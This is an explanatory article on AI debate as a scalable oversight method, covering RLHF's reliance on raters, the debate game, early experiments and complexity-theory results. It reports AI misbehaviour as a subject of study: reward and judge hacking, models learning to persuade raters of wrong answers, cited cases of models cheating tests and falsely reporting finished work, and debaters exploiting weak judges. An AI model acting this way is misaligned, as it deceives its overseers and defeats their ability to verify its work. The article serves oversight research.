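# AI debate and human oversight: how people might check what AI systems claim, and what policy has asked of the idea since 2023

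## Why people cannot simply check what an advanced AI says

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could never work out the answer alone could still rule correctly on an argument about it.

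Researchers consider debate a method of scalable oversight, which aims to keep supervision of an AI system reliable when the system is more capable than its supervisors. Debate is less direct than the ordinary method, in which people look at a model's output and judge whether it is good, but it is meant to address that method's weaknesses.

### How ratings become a training signal

A language model begins as a program that predicts the next piece of text, but prediction alone does not make it useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes asking Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then produced unrelated text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

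Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. An early version came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Their human overseer compared short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and those preferences stood in for a score that nobody had written down. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, in three steps:

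1. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

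The second step usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts which of two answers a person would choose based on the difference between their scores. If answer *a* scores r(a) and answer *b* scores r(b), the predicted chance that a person prefers *a* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made.

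The method worked well. The contractors preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But no person reviews anything in the third step. Human judgement enters through the rankings, so whatever the contractors failed to notice when ranking is missing from the score that drives the rest of the training.

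In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model rates answers in place of people. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two versions. In one, the language model picks the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices as before. In the other, the language model supplies the reward directly. In constitutional AI, a well-known variant from the AI company Anthropic, the rating model uses a written list of what makes a response desirable or undesirable. A model can rate far more answers than 40 contractors can, and on some subjects it will rate them better, but someone still has to know whether its ratings are right.

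RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert describes a newer part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that comes with tests. This saves human raters a lot of work, but it does little for questions that have no automatic test, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

### What training favours when the rater cannot tell

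Suppose a rater approves 90% of correct answers, 60% of wrong but persuasive answers, and 20% of wrong answers not written to persuade. Suppose also that a model gets 100 hard questions and can answer 50 of them correctly.

| | Wrong answers are plain | Wrong answers are persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers approved | 45 | 45 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 30 |
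| Total approved | 55 | 75 |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 18% | 40% |

When a model can find the correct answer, training on this rater's approval rewards giving it, because a correct answer earns 0.9 approvals on average and a persuasive wrong one 0.6. But on the other 50 questions, which the model can't answer correctly, it can gain 20 approvals by making its wrong answers persuasive, without learning anything. To gain as many through knowledge alone, it would have to get about 29 more questions right. Once its wrong answers are persuasive, each further correct answer adds only 0.3 approvals instead of 0.7, so the incentive to be accurate has fallen by more than half. A developer who sees the approval rate climb from 55% to 75% may well conclude that the model has improved.

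Nothing in the table depends on the rater being human. An AI rater with the same rates of approval would produce the same result.

This is a case of reward hacking, raising the training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If its designers reward it for using bleach because good cleaning tends to use a lot of it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. When the exploited error is in the judgement of whoever reads the arguments, researchers call it judge hacking.

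It is hard to say how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to win approval for wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished what developers want (correctness), what people approve in limited time, and the automatic score used in training. In one experiment, a small model answered questions about long stories, and people had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. After RLHF with a general-purpose reward model, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Among the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after.

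Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study's code. The training process had cut the stories so short that in roughly 86–88% of cases the model could not have known the answer, and the reward model never saw the story. When they repeated this experiment with a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the study's other two experiments. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

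So the original percentages are poor evidence about normal training. The two results still fit the arithmetic above. Training made the model more accurate when both it and the rater had access to the facts, but when neither did, the model could learn little except how to persuade. Neither version of the story experiment tested the case that matters most for advanced AI, in which the model could know the answer but the rater cannot tell whether it is right.

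*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that on work people judge badly, human approval does not show that an answer is correct, and training on approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper also cites results for models from early 2026 on programming tasks that had no solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Bowkis and colleagues say many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect that to change as tasks get harder to verify.

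### What "scalable oversight" has meant

The term "scalable oversight" comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where it originally referred to a problem about the time that checking takes. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot whose true goal was how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. They asked how to get good behaviour out of a few thorough checks and many quick ones. One suggestion was to let the robot learn which quick signs predict the result of a thorough inspection, and when.

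The 2016 definition assumed that the supervisor could judge the work, given enough time. Later researchers dropped that assumption. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the 2016 definition with one that Bowman and colleagues gave in 2022, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. More time would help a supervisor who is too busy to check the work, but it might not help one who lacks the skill to recognize a wrong answer. Debate is mainly an attempt to address the lack of skill, although it would save time as well.

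### Producing, checking, and checking a criticism

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, which leaves some room for hope. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. Irving and colleagues built their proposal on this difference. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and can judge others without being able to perform them. Ordinary RLHF needs only this ability to judge. Their example is a simulated robot doing a backflip. Few people could work out the movements of its joints, but anyone can see whether it landed.

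Some answers are beyond a person's ability to produce or even to judge. For example, a reviewer cannot vouch for a 10,000-line program in one afternoon. But if a critic points to one line and says that it deletes the backup before copying it, the reviewer can check that claim by reading that line and the few around it. The reviewer can reject the program after confirming a single fault, but would need confidence in all of it to approve it.

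A criticism can also be wrong in a way that the reviewer misses. Irving and colleagues accept this and propose looking for flaws in the criticism, then for flaws in those objections, and so on, until somebody makes a point simple enough for a person to judge. They think this series leads to debate. However, the reviewer learns only about the faults that a critic chooses to raise. If the critic has no reason to look for the real ones, or can't find them, the reviewer is little better off than before.

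A computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but it cannot settle whether the formal statement being proved expresses the intended claim. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with proofs of this kind. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (El Louadi, 2026) reports that one of them was still in dispute over this question four weeks later. Across the ten results, people needed to read only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs. However, those statements contained 218 specially written definitions, and only experts could say whether the definitions were the right ones.

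### Why it became pressing

Lambert credits RLHF, which relied on hired raters, with making the success of ChatGPT possible. By early 2023, the method accounted for much of the interest in how developers refine models after their first training. People were also asking what stronger systems would do. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) called effective oversight pivotal as systems grew more powerful, and named the cost of frequent human evaluation as one of the practical obstacles.

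By late 2026 models were doing a large amount of work that few people reviewed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names two ways in which human supervision of AI agents fails to keep up: the agent works faster than a person can review, or it works outside the reviewer's expertise. AI companies provide plenty of evidence of the first. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Remarks by individual employees are thin evidence about a whole company, though the code figures come from the companies. Bodkin and colleagues are also arguing for their own remedy, in which staff would have to explain their projects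 to independent auditors. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Mathematicians faced both difficulties at once. *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how AI models offered proofs of decades-old conjectures almost every week through the summer of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release industrial pollution, arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that there are not enough people to do that. Their essay is a polemic, and many of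 their colleagues disagree with its tone. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is much friendlier to the results and expects mathematicians to do new things with the ideas in them, but he also writes that people have yet to understand the papers.

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. Anyone who wants to use debate to oversee AI has three questions to settle: how to design a debate so that the debater defending the true answer has the advantage, what theory and experiments have shown so far about whether that debater does, and what rules can reasonably require of such methods. The third question has to take into account that "human oversight" in law means something different, namely a duty to have people able to understand, monitor, override or stop a system in use.

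## The debate game and the claim it rests on

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has only a few rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to make its own chance of winning as high as possible.

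The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the other's lies. If the rules rewarded both debaters for being honest, the two could agree on a lie and both collect the reward, because the judge has no separate way of knowing who is honest. The paper suggests that the judge choose whoever said "the most useful true thing" as the winner.

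In training, a model plays against a copy of itself, so the two sides start with equal ability. After training, developers can stop after step 2, taking the model's answer and skipping the debate. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with people at OpenAI, explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. One transcript is weak evidence for the winning answer, because the loser may have missed the decisive objection. The hope is that many verdicts, used as a training signal, produce a model that gives correct answers. People would not have to judge every debate, since a second model could learn to imitate their verdicts, much as a reward model does in RLHF.

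### Why one line of argument might be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes and Bob wins.

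The judge was wrongly sure twice in this exchange, first because they forgot the passport and then because they didn't know about the faster service. So the debate ends when a debater can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind, however confident the judge felt earlier.

The debaters never mentioned jet lag, the price of the flight or the weather in January. If each of six statements could be any of ten things, there would be a million possible debates, and the judge has read only one. That one may still be enough, because Alice chose to object about the passport. If she is good at predicting which objections will succeed, she picked her strongest one, and its failure suggests that jet lag and price would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who sees a single game of Go between two professionals can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur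 can't evaluate the moves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which develops the holiday example, adds that answers get worse when debaters predict badly, because important arguments never come up.

Alice isn't allowed to change her answer. If she had responded to Bali with "Wait, no, Hawaii", she would have lost, even if Hawaii was the best choice of the three, because Bob only had to beat Alaska. The rule gives a poor result for this one holiday, but over many rounds of training it should teach Alice to open with an answer that no rival can beat. Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument, in which a judge with limited time can settle questions that have far too many branches to inspect.

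### The central claim

Debate doesn't work if a liar can always find a good reply. Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only evidence can show whether this is true in a particular setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

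Debate could fail even if the claim is true. Honesty also has to be the outcome at every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater could do better by changing only its own. The central claim makes this plausible, since a liar who keeps losing to a good refuter has a reason to switch strategies. But real training only gets near an equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues admit that their hope of finding nearly honest behaviour near one is "far from a solid argument".

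Training also has to make both debaters honest and keep them that way. Once both are honest, they could forget how to refute lies because there are none left to refute. One debater could then go back to lying and win for a while, starting the cycle again. Developers could keep older versions of the model as opponents, but this may not break the cycle. Training by self-play had produced excellent players of Go and chess by 2018, though no theory guaranteed that it would work for every game.

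The last requirement is that models trained to debate be commercially competitive. Training a model to debate takes more computation than training it to answer directly, and arguing may use up some of the model's capacity. If the result is weaker or more expensive, developers may choose a less safe system. Irving and colleagues hope the loss will be small because looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think anyway.

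### A cat, a dog and one pixel

To test the claim on people, OpenAI built a website for a game with three players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can say anything they like and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal only one pixel during the debate, and the website guarantees that it is genuine.

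Suppose Alice truthfully says that the picture shows a cat and that a small rectangle marks its green eye. Bob can't admit that the rectangle shows an eye, so he says it shows a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob now has to make something up about those areas too, and each time he does, Alice has another place to check. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals that pixel.

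The judge may not even need to see a pixel. If Alice describes one falsely, Bob can reveal it and win at once, so if he doesn't reveal one, he is in effect conceding that she is right. One fact that the judge can be sure of is therefore enough to keep the whole debate honest, provided the debaters can reach it. Debate would not help a judge decide how a coin landed if nobody ever showed her the coin.

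Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player usually won when they played the game informally at OpenAI. They limited how quickly the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie. This is encouraging, but they published no count of wins, and a capable AI system might find it easier to make up detailed lies.

### The 2018 digit experiment

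The paper's only measured results come from a simpler game with no people and no language. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, or from four in a second version. Two debaters saw the full image and took turns revealing genuine non-black pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher won.

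A search program, rather than trained models, played the debaters. It chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 ways the rest of the game might go and using the judge to score them. For every image, the program tried all nine possible lies, and the liar got credit if any of them fooled the judge.

| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest debater's wins, liar not committed to a digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
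| Honest debater's wins, liar committed to a digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Half of the pixels in each debate came from a player trying to mislead the judge, yet the judge did much better than with random pixels. OpenAI's explanation was that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than that support a lie.

Commitment made a large difference. A liar who hadn't named a digit won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could suggest a 3 and switch to an 8 when the honest player's pixels ruled out the 3. Naming the digit first prevented this, just as the rules of the holiday debate stop Alice from changing her answer to Hawaii. Without commitment, the order of play also mattered. In the four-pixel version, the honest player won 68.4% of games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first, barely above the judge's 48.2% accuracy with random pixels.

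The lies that succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, and passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect this is because the rules let players show only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a white stroke.

The experiment provides little evidence about debates with human judges. Every statement was a fact about the image, whereas most statements in an argument are interpretations that a judge may misunderstand. The honest debater's advantage over the judge was that it could see more of the image, but advanced AI might also reason better. Because the researchers assigned one player to be honest and used search instead of training, the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose to be honest.

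### Questions that favour the liar

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turns the pixel game into a mathematical model. The debaters reveal true facts one at a time, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly after each one. If each debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the honest debater can reveal them all and the truth wins. If there is one more relevant fact than each debater has turns, the result can be as wrong as possible.

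For example, suppose a panel has 12 switches, and as far as the judge knows, each is equally likely to be on or off. The debate is about whether all 12 are on, which they are. The honest debater has five turns, enough to show that five switches are on. The liar talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the other seven are on at 1 in 128 and rules for the liar.

If the debate is in ordinary language, the honest debater can do much better by saying that all 12 switches are on and challenging the liar to name one that is off. Checking that one switch settles the matter. Kovařík and Carey think that broad claims like this, with rules that hold debaters to what they have said, are probably critical to debate's success. Their model leaves these out, which makes it harder on the honest debater than the cat-or-dog game.

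They found another problem that broad claims don't obviously solve. A liar may keep raising objections that take one turn to state and several to answer until the debate runs out of time, leaving the judge with a first impression that may be wrong.

Developers can look for some of these failures without knowing the right answer. Kovařík and Carey suggest having the debaters speak in the opposite order. If that changes the rewards much, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after every statement, because something is wrong if that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end.

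### When the judge already believes the falsehood

If the judge of the cat photograph were certain that cats never have green eyes, they would take Alice's green pixel as proof that the animal is a dog. The judge can check the pixel's colour but relies on their own beliefs to interpret it. If Alice knew about the mistake, she could win by arguing from the shape of the ears instead. Changing arguments would not help if the judge's false belief affected every available argument, as a strong political or moral conviction might.

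Irving and colleagues recognised that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. Because a debate follows a single path, the honest side may depend on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. They suggested using several judges, choosing people who are less prone to this bias, training them, or keeping debate to questions that people judge well. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that could help good judges reach answers they would never have found, but make bad judges' errors worse. If so, debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though the paper offers this as an intuition.

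Later evidence is milder. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate between two AI advisers improved accuracy by 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs. It also helped sceptical judges who had initially misjudged the claims, but their accuracy improved by only 4.7%.

A 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. Alice has to convince the judge that a statement is true, while Bob tries to refute it and may overrule a small share of the judge's answers. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds if the judge makes a few mistakes, wherever they fall. This protects against rare errors. But skilled debaters may steer towards unusual questions, and a judge who is reliable on everyday questions could be wrong about most of those.

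### Trials, debating contests and group discussions

In a trial, as in AI debate, experts explain details to a judge or jury who lack their knowledge. But a lawyer has to defend the client, whatever the facts. In the original AI debate game, the debaters choose their answers and can both choose the true one, so neither has to lie.

Competitive debating assigns sides too, and it penalises speakers who leave any of their opponents' points unanswered. In AI debate, refuting one point is enough to win. Without this rule, a debater could make 20 weak points and force the other side to answer them all, and the debate would no longer follow a single path. Judges may find the rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the second, the judge should rule against Bob but may still be thinking about the first. The rule also fits poorly with a case built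 from many pieces of weak evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point and lose only if they overstate their confidence.

Barnes once thought the poor quality of political debate was a bad sign for the idea, but later gave it less weight. As far as she could see, people had not tried very hard to design debates that favour the truth. Developers can also do things with AI debaters that they can't do with human ones, such as saving a copy early in the debate and questioning it later. The copy has no record of how the argument has developed since, so it can't adjust its answers to fit.

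The debate game can be confused with "multi-agent debate", in which several models discuss a question to improve their joint answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), three copies of a ChatGPT-based model answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own over two rounds. On arithmetic problems, this method was 81.8% accurate, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a simple majority vote. Unlike the debate game, it had no judge and no reward for winning, and its aim was agreement.

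Later papers found less benefit from the method. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement. In the worst case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a small model got 20.7% of a set of hard maths problems right after discussing them, compared with 48.3% when each copy reviewed its own work alone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied discussions of political and social questions and found that models kept their original answer in more than 90% of comparisons, however much they said they disagreed. These findings are reasons to doubt group discussion, but they don't count against judged debate, which can work even if neither debater changes its position.

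### Who chooses the sides

Researchers have changed the rule about choosing answers more than any other. Many experiments assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, as the digit game did. This guarantees a disagreement and helps with human debaters, who may prefer to tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. If the honest side beats every liar, a debater free to choose its answer should learn to be honest. In training, however, assigning answers gives the model a lot of practice at defending falsehoods.

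Letting debaters choose their sides avoids that, but it may leave them little to argue about. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* allows ties and predicts that strong debaters will often tie if honesty is the winning strategy, because anyone who disputes a true answer would lose. Frequent agreement would also give debaters less practice at refuting lies, which is how the cycle of forgetting begins.

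In the proposer-critic form, one model gives an answer and the other comments on it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree, and both models could win. They see this as a fairer test. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser, and consultancy looks worse than it should when they force the adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen. However, debate in this version is not zero-sum. Elasky and colleagues did not train the models on the verdicts, but if someone did, the two might learn to agree on wrong answers.

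Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, kept the two models opposed. The judge, a weaker model, votes eight times on whether the proposed answer is correct. If six votes favour the answer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward still rose with every vote against them. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. The researchers stopped this by limiting the critic to 150 words, though some objections might have needed more room.

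## How a short debate could settle a question too large for its judge

A judge who reads one debate never sees most of the arguments that the debaters could have made. Irving and colleagues claimed that one debate can still be enough, and they supported the claim with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. The result assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that is a computer program. Later papers replace some of these assumptions with more realistic ones.

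### Problems that are easy to check

The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For a problem with 100 items, the square is 10,000. A method that tries every possible selection from those 100 items must try about 10^30 selections (a 1 followed by 30 zeros), far too many for any computer.

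The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs of people. But nobody knows a much faster way to find such a group than trying every possible one.

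Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that two related classes differ. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this does not settle whether P equals NP.

### What each turn adds

Suppose the judge is a program that always finishes in polynomial time and answers yes or no. Without help, it can settle only problems in P. If Alice may make one statement first, it can settle problems in NP, because she can give it a solution to check. Irving and colleagues put ordinary reinforcement learning at this level.

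Suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has exactly 300 members. Alice can name a group of 300, but that doesn't rule out a larger one. So Bob can then try to name a group of 301. Alice is right if there is a group of 300 and every group of 301 that Bob might name includes at least two people who are not friends. The judge only has to check the groups that the debaters name.

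Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all", as in a chess problem. "White mates in two" means there is a move for White such that, for all of Black's replies, there is a second move that gives checkmate.

| Turns | What has to be true for Alice to win | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge says yes unaided | P |
| 1 | There is a statement that makes the judge say yes | NP |
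| 2 | There is a statement such that, for all replies, the judge says yes | Σ₂P |
| 3 | There is a statement such that, for all replies, there is an answer that makes the judge say yes | Σ₃P |
| A number that grows with the question | "There is" and "for all" keep alternating | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse its memory, a small amount can support a very long computation. A counter with 100 binary digits, for example, can count to about 10^30. One problem in PSPACE is determining whether the first player can force a win at Go when the game has a turn limit. Another is determining what state a simulated physical system will reach after exponentially many steps.

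Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer after a polynomial number of turns if both debaters play perfectly. For example, to debate whether the first player in Go can force a win, the debaters play one game, and the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score.

The value of the extra turns depends partly on the unproved belief that P and NP differ. If they were equal, a polynomial-time program could answer, without debaters, any question that a debate with a fixed number of turns could settle.

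Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. They don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE, and a person is not a program with a known running time. They take the theorem to suggest that a weak judge doesn't have to limit what a trained system can do. In principle, the limit could instead be the models' ability and how well developers can train them.

### Six primes or seven

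There are six prime numbers up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven, and the judge doesn't want to count. The rules require Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and Alice has to split that count too.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
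|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up, then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses.

Alice could have put the extra prime in the lower half, but then Bob would have disputed that half. She had to put it in one half or the other, because two true counts would have added up to six, not to the total she had claimed. If she had said six at the start, both of her counts would have been true at every split, and Bob would have had nothing to gain by disputing either one. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true number.

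Each turn halves the range, so doubling the range adds only one turn. A range of 1,024 numbers takes 10 turns, and a range of just over a million takes 20. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but the judge only has to do 20 additions and test one number.

The same method works for a long calculation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

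However, the judge relies completely on Bob's choices. If he had disputed 1–8 on the first turn, Alice would have been defending a true count and her lie would have won. Bob needs to know which half is wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to count the primes himself. That is easy up to 16, but for numbers of up to 200 digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10^100 steps, which is impossible in practice. The theorem keeps the judge's work small only by assuming that the debaters can do computations of this size.

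### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems can't carry out 10^100 steps, so the theorem offers little reassurance about them if honesty wins only when the honest debater can search through every possibility. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove this assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They wanted rules under which the honest debater can beat a liar with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than it would take to solve the problem. They also wanted the number of questions put to people not to grow with the length of the task.

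In the simplest method, Alice and Bob each carry out the task and write down every step. Bob compares the two records and points to a step of Alice's that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it. If every step is right, he has no error to point to. Extra computing power therefore doesn't help either debater win by lying.

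For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T. A task of a million steps would take the debater something like 20 million operations (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20), but the judge would still check one step.

Some steps may call for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI system, in which a misplaced comma could cost millions and only a person can say what a passage means. Paying experts to read the whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. In their model, the debaters predict what people would say about each passage, and the judge asks real people only about the passage in dispute, so the number of sentences people read stays the same however long the contract is.

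This method covers less than the 2018 theorem. The debaters must be able to finish the task in polynomial time and leave a written record that people could check in full, given enough time. Counting the primes up to 200 digits doesn't qualify. Alice may also propose her own solution and argue for it, but people must likewise be able, in principle, to check the whole argument. Otherwise, she might offer an obfuscated argument, with an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

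### When people disagree with one another

Two experts may read the same passage differently, and people may likewise disagree on most questions that call for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat the human answer to a question as the reply of a randomly chosen person, instead of the single fixed answer assumed so far.

The 2024 version of the paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to leave out any study with a clear flaw in its methods. For one study, Alice predicts that 75% of people would see such a flaw. The debate has to continue with the study either in or out, and neither debater should get to choose. So each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The result is the sum of the two numbers with anything before the decimal point dropped, so 0.62 and 0.81 give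 0.43. Because this is below 0.75, the debate continues as if a person had found a flaw. As long as one debater's number is truly random, the other can't influence the result.

If Bob thinks Alice's prediction of 75% is wrong, he stops the debate there. The judge asks human raters about that one study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long task, so the theorem applies only if the final result is fairly insensitive to them. The paper measures this sensitivity with a number K. If the chance of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of the final result changes by less than K points. An average over a large survey easily meets the requirement, because a few changed answers barely move it. The theorem can't help with a question like whether an odd number of people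 said yes, because one changed answer reverses the result.

Under these conditions, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the liar does. Repeating the debate independently and taking the majority verdict raises this figure, to about 98% with 101 debates. The researchers used a computer to check a version of the proof.

The number of human answers needed depends on K and not on the length of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues correctly describe it as constant, but the constant can be very large. With K equal to 1, the published rules require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to notice when a prediction is off by as little as one part in 600. The number grows with the square of K, so a task that is ten times as sensitive needs a hundred times as many ratings. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, but with a weaker guarantee.

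### Whether the second debater is necessary

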